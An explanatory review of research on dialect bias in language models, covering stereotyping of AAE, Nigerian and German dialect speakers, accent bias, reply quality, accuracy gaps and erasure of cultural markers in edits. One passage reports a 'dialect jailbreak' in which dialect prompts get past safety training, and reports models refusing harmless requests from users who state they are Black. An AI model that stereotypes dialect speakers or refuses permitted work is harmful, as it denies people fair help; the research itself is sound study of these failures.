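Americans associate African American English (AAE) with Black people, and it has less prestige at school and work than standard American English. A model that describes AAE speakers as ignorant could therefore be reproducing a stereotype about Black people or one about anyone who doesn't use the standard variety. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a general dislike of dialects does not adequately explain their results. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that preliminary tests with Indian and Appalachian English found similar but weaker biases. Appalachian English also has low prestige, but most of its speakers are white, so race is unlikely to explain the bias against it. The stronger bias against AAE suggests that race contributes to it, provided the texts in each dialect differed equally from standard English.

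Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at the AI ethics conference AIES 2026. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences. Each group expressed a single meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave the sentences to ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and measured how strongly the models associated the writer with words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable".

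The two Nigerian varieties help separate the effect of race from that of prestige. Both have mostly Black speakers, but Nigerian Standard English is the English of government and national news, while Pidgin has less official prestige. If the models respond mainly to race, they should rate writers of both varieties below writers of SAE. If they respond mainly to prestige, Nigerian Standard English should do about as well as SAE, and Pidgin should do worse. However, a model may also rate both varieties lower because it treats them as foreign. It may rate Nigerian Standard English as highly as SAE because a short sentence can look the same in both.

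The experiment presents the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), Abdullah explains that the team chose housing partly because human discrimination there is so well documented, and partly because companies already propose AI tools for rental platforms.

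According to Dalhousie News, the models associated the dialects with different stereotypes. The experiment produced more than half a million scores, but this number makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 260 sentence groups, four varieties, ten models and three relationships give 31,200 combinations, so each combination must have produced at least 16 scores on average. How well the results apply to other texts depends mainly on the 260 groups. Orji says that any difference between the versions must come from the dialect, but this assumes that the versions are equally formal as well as equal in meaning. Formality is particularly hard to keep constant with Pidgin, which people mostly use in informal settings.

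A small test suggests that language models can penalise even an established national standard of English. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba had GPT-4 rate the professionalism of news texts in Standard English and Nigerian English. GPT-4 gave the Nigerian versions lower scores and described some of their features as errors or informalities. The test used only four pairs of texts, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

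German dialects offer a comparison that doesn't involve the American racial divide. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, cite an estimate that more than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. They paired texts in seven dialects with Standard German versions and gave them to ten models. In one kind of task, the models associated the writers with traits. In the other, they made decisions about the writers, such as which one should get a job that requires little education.

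DW's *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 attached stereotypes to dialect speakers in nearly all tests, describing them as uneducated, as farm workers and as needing anger management. These stereotypes concern class and region, so models can be biased against a dialect's speakers without associating the dialect with a racial minority. This is consistent with the evidence that race matters for AAE, since a dialect can carry both kinds of stigma.

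Dialect speakers normally use Standard German for formal writing, so a text in Bavarian is a more unusual choice than a conversation in Bavarian. This complicates the comparison, as does the inclusion of North Frisian among the seven varieties, because linguists usually classify it as a separate language and a model may barely understand it. A model that describes a dialect speaker as rural could also be guessing accurately where people speak the dialect, but that doesn't justify calling the speaker uneducated or angry.

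### Naming the dialect and comparing two writers

AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that the models' bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. By contrast, the models Hofmann and colleagues tested became more positive when the prompt openly mentioned race. Safety training may explain the difference, since developers have good reason to watch for a racial label like "Black" and are much less likely to pay the same attention to the name of a way of speaking, such as "Bavarian dialect".

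A similar result for AAE supports this explanation. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE increased the bias. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race without showing a text in dialect, whereas these prompts named the dialect and included the tweet.

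The experiment mainly compared how models rated tweets shown one at a time with how they rated an AAE tweet and its SAE translation shown together. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, paired as opposites such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. The researchers ran each rating five times and used the most frequent answer.

The researchers expressed the gap between the SAE and AAE ratings as an effect size, as with the reward models' scores. The models generally rated the AAE tweets worse even when they were shown only those tweets, and the gap grew when they were shown both versions. Llama models other than Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent, and their bias did not reliably grow when the tweets had no dialect labels.

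Kondapally and colleagues argue that side-by-side comparison is closer to real uses such as ranking job applicants, and that tests with single texts may underestimate the bias. A company that checks its model on one application at a time could therefore miss a problem that appears when the model draws up a shortlist. But the experiment is an extreme case, because the two tweets say the same thing and differ in little except dialect. Real applications also differ in experience and qualifications, which could make dialect matter less.

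The larger gap may also partly reflect the coarse five-point scale. If a model's underlying ratings for two tweets are 3.4 and 3.1, both could become a 3 when rated separately, but in a direct comparison the model might give one a 4 to show the difference. The researchers also looked at the probability of each of the five scores to detect preferences that the final ratings hide.

The ratings concern the tweets, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about the people who wrote them. "Unsophisticated" could fairly describe a tweet's style, particularly if its translation is more formal. Rating the tweet lower for intelligence is harder to defend when both versions express the same thought. Both studies also use the same tweets, which earlier researchers had selected with a statistical model that was 99.9% confident they were AAE. Crowd workers had written the translations. If those workers polished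 the writing as well as changing the dialect, both results are affected, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be with new texts.

### Writing in a dialect and stating an identity

People seldom tell a chatbot their race, but their writing may suggest it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stated identity with dialect, using 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, such as one about criticism of anarchism. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, had to complete each in one sentence. Some prompts opened with a statement in SAE that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but phrased the request in SAE, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Across the six kinds of prompt, the two models produced 26,628 answers.

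Saying "I'm Black" made models refuse more often and give answers less similar to the original Wikipedia sentences. When the prompts were in dialect, refusals fell to almost zero, and the answers were slightly more similar to Wikipedia than those to SAE prompts. The answers to dialect prompts were also more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets a request past a model's safety training. They suspect that this training teaches models to respond to words that name a group but not to less direct signals.

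The finding resembles the gap between overt and covert stereotypes in GPT-4. In both cases, naming a group makes the model cautious in a way that dialect does not. The finding also shows that dialect speakers do not always get worse service. Most of these requests were harmless, so refusing them was a failure to help. More negative answers may not be harmful either, since an accurate sentence about criticism of anarchism has to be somewhat negative.

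The prompts make it difficult to attribute the effect to dialect. The SAE version is a plain instruction to write a one-sentence response. The AAE version starts with "Yo", asks for help and, as printed in the paper, includes the phrase "hit with a me", which is not AAE grammar. The researchers revised the wording with a language model and checked it against descriptions of the dialects, but did not have native speakers write it. Each dialect had one such request, repeated over thousands of topics, so despite the large number of answers, other AAE requests might not have the same effect. A casual SAE request would have helped separate dialect from informality.

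In the prompts that state an identity, the user also says he is a man and a sales executive, while the dialect prompts include neither detail. The cleanest comparison is therefore between users who say they are Black and users who say they are white, because those prompts differ in a single word. Prompts in which users say they are Black differ from prompts written in AAE in several ways.

### Accents in spoken prompts

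Models that accept audio can be tested with recorded voices, as in the original method. *VIBE* (2026) tests whether the answers of audio-language models change with the speaker's accent. In the first test, every speaker read the same paragraph. The researchers then repeated the test with L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English recordings by speakers with various first languages. The ranking of the models by accent bias was similar in both tests, with a correlation of 0.76, so the differences between models do not seem to depend on one set of recordings.

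In the second test, the bias was largest when the models gave advice (8.25 on the paper's scale) and smallest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97), so a result from one task may be a poor guide to another. The second collection has only 24 speakers, who differ in pitch and pace as well as accent. Unlike Lambert's bilingual speakers, they did not each record the text in two guises, so it is harder to be sure that the models responded to accent alone.

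### From test prompts to real decisions

Hofmann and colleagues asked language models to sentence someone based on a tweet about bad dreams, something no court does. They say that they do not support such uses and that they wanted to see whether dialect influences a decision when there is no real evidence. The lack of evidence makes the test sensitive, but the test doesn't show how much dialect would matter alongside a police report or an employment history.

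How much dialect changes a decision could depend on the other evidence. In both the conviction and the death-penalty tests, the odds of the harsher outcome were about 1.3 times as high with AAE as with SAE. As a rough calculation, suppose dialect had the same effect on the odds of rejecting a tenant. An applicant with a 50% chance of rejection would then face a chance of about 57%, while one with a 5% chance would face about 6.4%. Among 10,000 applicants like the second, that would mean about 140 additional rejections. Orji also notes in her interview with Smith that automated systems can handle thousands of applications. The factor of 1.3 is uncertain, since it comes from old models and may shrink when a model has better evidence.

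Whether biased probabilities lead to biased decisions also depends on the software. Abdullah says the bias he and Orji measured is in the model's word probabilities rather than its final text, so tests of finished answers will miss it. If a chatbot always writes "approve", a slightly higher probability of "reject" may never affect an applicant. But it can matter if a company ranks people by those probabilities, or if the two words are almost equally likely.

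*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested a product in public use, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects, particularly when the prompts contained typing errors. This difference in service does not show that Rufus judges those customers more negatively. To show that a deployed hiring or housing system rejects people because of their dialect, researchers would need access to its decisions, or pairs of test applications like the telephone calls to landlords.

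Researchers test current commercial models less, partly because matched guise probing needs word probabilities, which companies often restrict. These restrictions kept GPT-4 out of several analyses in 2024. Abdullah and Orji used only open-weight models, as did Haq and Saldías. Asking for ratings or decisions doesn't require these probabilities, so researchers could include GPT-5 mini in the German tests and a small GPT-4 model in the side-by-side comparison. Neither is among the most capable models of late 2026. Bias has persisted through several generations of models, so it is risky to assume that the newest ones are free of it, but the percentages from 2024 don't measure how the newest models behave.

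## What models write back to people who use a dialect

People who write to a chatbot in a dialect mostly want help, such as travel tips or the answer to a maths problem. Even a model that does not stereotype them can serve them badly by misreading the request or replying in a tone they find condescending.

### ChatGPT's replies in ten varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, compared replies to messages in ten varieties of English: Standard American English, standard British English, African American English, and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each variety, from sources such as private letters, Reddit posts and text messages. That model and GPT-4, which they used later in the study, are now several generations old.

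For each variety, the researchers listed ten distinctive features, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay", and counted them in the messages and the replies. Replies to SAE messages had 78% as many of these features as the messages themselves, and replies to British English had 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian and 10% for Kenyan English, and between 2% and 4% for the other five varieties, including AAE. Most of the features that remained in the replies were vocabulary repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan dish.

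The British figure does not show that ChatGPT wrote British English, because all eight grammatical features that it kept, such as the "-s" in "that helps", also belong to SAE. Spelling is a better guide. About 45% of the British messages had distinctively British spelling, compared with about 5% of the replies. The more recent *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that replies to all varieties converged on standard English, but that preference tuning favoured matching a user's British spelling over matching stigmatised varieties.

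A reply in standard English can still be good, so Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate 879 replies to messages in their own variety, scoring nine qualities on five-point scales. Compared with the average for the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight scored 25% higher for demeaning content, 19% higher for stereotyping and 15% higher for condescension. They scored 9% lower for comprehension and 8% lower for naturalness, but 10% higher for respect. Speakers of all eight varieties except AAE found the replies more stereotyping.

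These percentages compare average scores, so they do not mean that a quarter of the replies were demeaning. Unlike in a matched guise test, the messages differed in content as well as variety. Each group of speakers also rated only replies to its own variety, so a score of 3 from a Jamaican rater may not mean the same as a 3 from an American one.

The researchers also told the models to match the message's style and tone. With this instruction, GPT-3.5's scores fell by 6% for comprehension and rose by 9% for stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension but 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". However, the rise in stereotyping from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger for the two standard varieties (39%) than for the others (14%), so exaggerated imitation was also a problem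 for speakers of standard varieties. The study tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, though most people would have used it without one.

### Which continuations models favour after AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines the preference for SAE in six open-weight models, using a new collection called REAL-AAE. The researchers started with tweets that an earlier project had classified as AAE. They had Gemini 3 Flash translate each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE, which produced 17,479 sets of three texts. Three native speakers checked 2,000 sets. The abstract cites 91.3% "semantic agreement", which is how often all three speakers agreed on whether the meaning had survived, not the share of translations they accepted.

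The first test asks a model to label each text as positive, negative or neutral. If the label changes between the AAE and SAE versions, the dialect may be responsible, but so may a bad translation. Suppose Gemini mistook a joke for an insult. The SAE version would really be more negative, and a model that labelled it so would be right. To exclude such cases, the researchers use a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance:

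cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label).

The vertical bar means "given that". In the example, the insult would usually carry over into the back-translation, so the back-translation's label would differ from the original's and the measure would exclude the tweet. Suppose a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label for 90 of 100 tweets, and gives the SAE version that label too for 72 of those 90. Its cDGI is 72/90, or 0.80. The researchers also include only tweets whose back-translation the native speakers found natural, so that the condition compares two texts in AAE.

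The measure can still miss errors that the back-translation undoes. If the SAE version loses a tweet's warmth and the back-translation restores it, the tweet stays in the sample, and the model may look biased for responding to a real difference between the two versions.

The second test concerns continuations. The researchers cut each text in two and calculated how probable a model finds the SAE and AAE versions of the second half after each version of the first. The logarithm of a probability is 0 for a certain event and becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely. For each pair of texts, they calculate

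b(SAE) = log P(SAE ending) − log P(AAE ending), after the SAE beginning,

b(AAE) = log P(AAE ending) − log P(SAE ending), after the AAE beginning.

The log-probability bias is the average of b(SAE) − b(AAE) over all pairs. In one of the paper's examples, the AAE text is "I was finna call you later, but I hadda finish my homework first", and the SAE text has "going to" and "had to" instead. With invented values, the log-probabilities after the SAE beginning might be −12 for the SAE ending and −32 for the AAE ending, so b(SAE) is −12 − (−32) = 20. After the AAE beginning, they might be −22 for the AAE ending and −16 for the SAE ending, so b(AAE) is −22 − (−16) = −6. The bias for this pair is then 20 − (−6) = 26. A model that favoured the matching ending by 20 in both cases would score 0.

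In a third test, the model chose between the two endings in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the results of all three.

| Model | cDGI | Log-probability bias | AAE ending chosen after AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.866 | 89.3 | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.827 | 60.6 | 40.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.815 | 57.3 | 43.4% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.792 | 70.8 | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.583 | 68.9 | 50.5% |
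| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.525 | 34.9 | 44.6% |

The low cDGI values for Llama and DeepSeek mostly reflect unstable labelling. Llama gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 27.8% of the time. Dividing this by its cDGI suggests that it gave even the two AAE versions the same label only about half the time. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 97%, yet its AAE and SAE labels matched for only 85% of tweets. Gemma is therefore clearer evidence that dialect affects the label, even though it has the best overall score.

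Gemma also has the largest log-probability bias, even though it usually chose the AAE ending in the multiple-choice test. The results can differ partly because the bias score combines both contexts. If b(AAE) in the example were +6, the model would favour the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, but the score would still be 14. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, gives a more direct comparison. The SAE ending had lower perplexity for all six models, even after an AAE beginning.

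Part of this advantage may come from spelling. SAE has one accepted spelling for most words, while writers of AAE can choose among "hadda", "had ta" and "had to". A model that correctly predicted an AAE ending would have to split its probability among these spellings, so each could still be less probable than the SAE ending.

The multiple-choice results depend heavily on where the researchers cut the texts. When they cut at the midpoint instead of at a shift in meaning, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 60.1% of the time, up from 40.1%. They attribute the rise to cuts that left words missing or repeated where the two varieties met, which made the mismatched ending ungrammatical. The log-probability bias barely changed, so they treat it as the main measure.

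The researchers compared the bias across texts with different AAE features to find out which ones trigger the preference. Clause-level constructions, especially negative concord as in "ain't nobody", had the highest bias score in every model. Words placed before the verb, as in "she done finished", also had fairly strong effects, while habitual "be" and auxiliary forms such as "we was" had weaker ones. A steering method that changes the models' internal activations reduced the overall preference without removing it.

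The models in these tests only scored ready-made endings, so they did not correct anyone's writing, despite the paper's title. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had models write the next turn of a conversation themselves. They took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews in which an African American interviewer spoke with someone they knew well, because people are less likely to switch to SAE in that setting. Each prompt contained five turns, the name of the next speaker and a one-line summary of what that person would say. It did not mention dialect.

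GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 50 versions of each turn, and Gemini did so both with and without reasoning. A separate classifier checked these for five features of AAE, including negative concord and habitual "be". It found at least one in 7.5% of GPT's turns, 7.1% of Gemini's without reasoning and 5.0% of Gemini's with reasoning, compared with 14% of the turns spoken by people. There were only 100 human turns, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 22%, and the size of the gap is uncertain. The summaries may also have made the models more likely to write in SAE, since at least the published example is in SAE.

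Gemini recognised AAE better with reasoning than without, but used the dialect less, so failure to recognise it does not explain the gap. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked whether an excerpt contained a given AAE feature, Gemini with reasoning found 98% of the cases on average, and 85% of its positive answers were right. Without reasoning, it found 91%, but only 57% of its positive answers were right. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and programming problems, which are mostly in standard English, may push reasoning models away from dialect, but they did not test this.

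### AAE on request

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B write tweets in AAE, as well as long life stories told by an African American from a named city. A program then searched these texts, along with real tweets and interviews, for seven grammatical features. The table shows how often three of these features appeared per 10,000 sentences.

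| Feature | Text type | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| "Ain't" | tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Negative concord | tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual "be" | interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be" | tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

All three models can produce these features, but not in the proportions people use. Llama used "ain't" in its tweets more than three times as often as people did, but used habitual "be" a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people in tweets but hardly ever used "ain't" in life stories. Its low figures for life stories may be partly due to the prompt, which did not name AAE as the tweet prompt had. It asked for a natural, conversational story by an African American speaker.

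The models also used the features with different grammatical subjects than people did. People in the interviews said "he ain't" and "she ain't", but none of the three models wrote either phrase in its life stories. This comparison has a similar weakness, because interviewees respond to questions and may talk more about others than a narrator telling their own life story.

Dunlap and McCoy report that their program was at least 96% accurate for every feature, but high accuracy means little when a feature is rare. The program found a missing "is" or "are", as in "she fun", in about 3.5% of the interview sentences, so a program that never reported this feature would also have been about 96% accurate. The counts for "ain't" are much more reliable, because the program only has to find one word.

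The life stories also repeated stereotypes about Black Americans. The researchers read ten stories per model and often found absent fathers, gangs and an escape from poverty through basketball or the army. The stories were more positive in tone than the real interviews, especially those from GPT-4o-mini. Because the prompt gave the narrator's race, these themes cannot be attributed to dialect alone.

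*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1, one of 17 models tested, struggled to identify and generate dialects. The paper goes too far in arguing that a model that can't distinguish Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English can't reliably understand requests in them. People often understand a stranger whose accent they can't place.

### Accuracy on questions in dialect

Questions with known answers can test how well models serve dialect speakers without relying on subjective judgment. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a program called Multi-VALUE to convert multiple-choice questions from Standard American English (SAE) into six other varieties. For example, the program turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying" in African American English (AAE). The paper reports that accuracy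 falls by up to about 20 percentage points, but this figure includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. The table compares it with the change across all converted questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | AAE, all questions | AAE, only those right in SAE | Singaporean, all questions | Singaporean, only those right in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | +0.1 | −15.6 | 0.0 | −21.6 |
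| Mistral 7B | −1.8 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.3 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

If a test includes only questions that a model got right in SAE, the model's score can only stay the same or fall when those questions are reworded in a dialect. Gemma 2B answered 34% of the MMLU questions correctly in SAE. Many of those right answers were probably guesses, and almost any rewording would change some of them. In Singaporean English, it lost 21.6% of them but gained about as many on questions it had got wrong in SAE, so its overall accuracy did not change. The change across all questions is therefore a better estimate of how much worse a model serves dialect speakers. For GPT-4o-mini, that change was between 0.7 and 2.3 points for AAE on the three tests used.

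Pan and colleagues also applied the grammatical rules one at a time. Three rules caused much of the loss in accuracy: using "it" where SAE has "there" (as in "it's a problem" for "there's a problem"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". Each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss on questions that it applied to and that the model had answered correctly in SAE. Developers could therefore concentrate on a few constructions shared by several dialects.

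In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared AAE with West African Pidgin English. They converted 100 factual questions into AAE with an online dialect tool and into Pidgin with a translation model, then had a speaker check the results.

| Model | Errors in SAE | Errors in AAE | Errors in Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
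| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

None of the differences for AAE was statistically significant. For Pidgin, the increases for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.032) and Grok (p = 0.007) were significant, but only Grok's would remain significant after correction for six comparisons. The tests also treat the SAE error rates as exact, although those rates also come from only 100 questions. Error rates were high even in SAE, partly because some of the reference answers were out of date.

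Responses rarely indicated that the model had not understood a question. One model misread "Chai", a West African exclamation in a question about NASA, as a scientist's name and answered on that basis. A user who doesn't already know the answer may not notice such a mistake.

Reasoning problems rewritten by dialect speakers produced larger gaps. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a test set of 1,216 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning that 13 AAE speakers rewrote in AAE. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewritten problems sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE.

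GPT-4o had one of the largest drops, from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four-fifths of the drop came from the planning problems, where its success rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt told it to work step by step, the planning gap shrank to 10 points and the overall gap to about 4 points. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. Telling models to first rephrase a problem in standard English generally helped, but they still did worse than on the original SAE problems, and the longer answers cost more.

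These models date from 2024 or earlier. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, rebuilt ReDial as a multiple-choice test and ran it on eight newer or comparable models. All eight scored lower in AAE than in SAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5, working step by step, scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE, so an AAE speaker would get about a third more wrong answers (12.0% rather than 8.9%). Yang also corrected mistakes in some of the original SAE problems, which may have made them slightly easier.

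A possible cause of the accuracy gap is the way programs split text into tokens. "Building" may be a single token while "buildin'" becomes three. Yang had nine smaller models process the same problems letter by letter, which removes this difference. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how the prompt is split does not seem to be the main cause. Splitting could still have contributed during training, when the models learned from text split in the usual way.

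### Dialect made by rules and dialect written by speakers

Tests that use dialect text generated by rules can understate the problem, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. Lin and colleagues compared rule-generated text with speakers' own versions by applying grammatical rules to the SAE problems in ReDial. Accuracy generally fell as they added more AAE features, but even the most heavily altered problems reduced it less than the speakers' versions did.

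A rule changes only one construction in a sentence, whereas people writing in their own dialect also choose different phrases and word requests differently. One AAE speaker rewrote "encode the answer" in an SAE problem as "wrap it up". Another began an instruction with "you gon' write a python function", which GPT-4o treated as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function a particular name. No rule that deletes "is" or adds a second negative would produce such a sentence. The word "up" was among those that best distinguished the speakers' versions from the originals, but it doesn't appear in the usual lists of AAE features.

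Mire and colleagues used rules to convert their reward-model questions into African American English, so the four-point drop in accuracy they found could be larger with prompts written by speakers of the dialect.

Some of the extra difficulty in ReDial may come from rewording rather than dialect. "Wrap it up" is less precise than "encode the answer" in any variety. Lin and colleagues tried to rule out general difficulty by adding typing errors to the SAE problems until they were as unpredictable to the models as the AAE ones. The larger models still did worse on AAE. But typing errors don't change the phrasing, so testing the effect of rewording would require a casual SAE version of each problem. The researchers also did not have AAE speakers solve both versions, which would have shown whether the rewriting made any problems harder for people.

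Rule-made text can also make a dialect look harder for a model than it is when people write it. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested email agents, programs that find messages and act on them, and found that they did worse with dialect requests on all three of its test sets. The loss remained even when the agents had found the right email. But the researchers applied every rule wherever it could apply, which few speakers would do, and they describe the result as a deliberate worst case. The same method can make a dialect look too easy or too hard, depending on how many rules a program applies and which phrases it leaves alone.

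## What is lost when a model edits a text

A person who asks a model to correct a finished email has already decided what to say, and the edited version goes out under their name. To measure how often such edits remove cultural markers, Navneet and colleagues collected 1,490 texts from email archives, social media and news articles. Of these, 601 are in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English.

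### Counting markers before and after an edit

A program searched the texts for 108 markers from the three non-American varieties and found 624 instances. Some markers are vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to move a meeting earlier). Others express politeness or social position, such as "kindly" and "lah", or are grammatical constructions, such as "discuss about".

Five open-weight models then edited every text under three prompts. The baseline prompt asked them to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct". The neutral prompt asked for better clarity and grammar, and the preservation prompt added an instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions". All five models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. One of them, DeepHat, is a programming model adapted for cybersecurity, which few people would use to edit an email.

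The Identity Erasure Rate is the share of a text's markers that the edit removes:

IER = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original.

"Kindly do the needful & revert back" has three markers. If the output keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. The rate is undefined for a text without markers, because the formula would divide by zero.

The Semantic Preservation Score estimates how much of the meaning survives. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For the original's vector a and the output's vector b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

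SPS = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the vectors. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical texts score 1.

The table shows the results for the baseline prompt. Each marker counts five times, once for each model.

| Type of marker | Example of an edit | Possible removals | Removals | Share |
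|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 990 | 708 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" → "discuss" | 830 | 467 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "revert back" → "respond" | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1% |
| All | | 3,120 | 1,657 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted that politeness markers would be the most vulnerable to removal. A model can drop "kindly" without changing what the recipient has to do, so preserving the content does little to protect the word.

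### Why the average is 10% when half the markers disappear

The paper's main result is that models erase 10.26% of cultural markers on average, which seems to contradict the 53.1% in the table. The 10.26% figure averages the rates for individual texts across all three prompts. The difference in prompts explains little of the gap, since the average for the baseline prompt alone is 11.56%.

The likely explanation is that texts without markers were counted as zeros. The paper states that every text contains at least one marker and that the rate leaves out texts with none. But 624 markers cannot cover 1,490 texts, and the baseline average is based on 7,450 outputs, which is every text multiplied by five models. If only two texts out of ten contain markers and a model removes half the markers in each, the average rate is 50% for those two texts but only 10% when the other eight are counted as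 zeros.

If so, roughly 22% of the texts contained markers, with about two in each. The 53.1% figure is more relevant to someone who uses these expressions.

The zeros lower every model's average in the same proportion, so they don't affect the ranking. With the baseline prompt, Mistral-7B had the highest average removal rate (20.5%) and Qwen3-8B the lowest (3.5%). Rescaled to match the 53.1%, these rates suggest that Mistral removed about nine markers in ten and Qwen3 about one in seven.

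However, Qwen3 also preserved meaning worst, with a score of 0.589, while Mistral preserved it best, with 0.857. Across all five models, the more markers a model kept, the less its output resembled the original. Qwen3's results may be due to its ability to write out its reasoning before it answers. If some of that reasoning ended up in the outputs, any markers it quoted would count as preserved, while the extra text would lower the similarity. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether this happened.

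Navneet and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between keeping markers and keeping meaning. The preservation prompt supports this conclusion, because it reduced erasure while slightly raising the average preservation score, from 0.742 to 0.755. Their own argument is that erasure explains only 6.1% of the variation in the preservation score. This is weaker evidence, because texts without markers have an erasure rate of zero however badly a model distorts them, which would weaken any relationship between erasure and the score.

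The researchers had a language model label whether the edited texts preserved the markers, and its labels agreed with their automatic measures 89% of the time. This supports the counts, but no speakers of the three varieties judged the texts, so the study can't show whether an Indian manager would find the edited email less respectful.

The study also lacks a list of American markers, though it includes American texts, so it can't show whether the models would replace "touch base" or "circle back" as readily as "do the needful". If they would, Indian writers would still lose something, but the edits would be evidence of a general tendency to replace office idiom rather than of bias against World Englishes.

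### Prompts, copying and choosing among drafts

The preservation prompt reduced the average erasure rate from 11.56% to 8.21%, a fall of 29%. The neutral prompt, which did not mention culture, achieved about two-thirds of that reduction, lowering the rate to 9.34%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from no longer asking the model to sound professional. If the share of markers removed also fell by 29%, the models would still have removed about 38% of them.

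Some of the surviving markers may also have lost their function. The paper reports that "false preservation" in Mistral's edits rose from 8% to 23% with the preservation prompt. In these cases, a word such as "kindly" stays and is counted as preserved in the erasure rate, but it becomes ordinary politeness instead of a sign of deference.

Navneet and colleagues also tried two methods that work during or after generation and, unlike steering and fine-tuning, don't change the model. In constrained decoding, a program tags the markers in the original and makes the model copy them by restricting its word choices. On 200 texts, this reduced erasure by 47% and kept the preservation score within 2% of the baseline, but it can protect only expressions that someone has listed.

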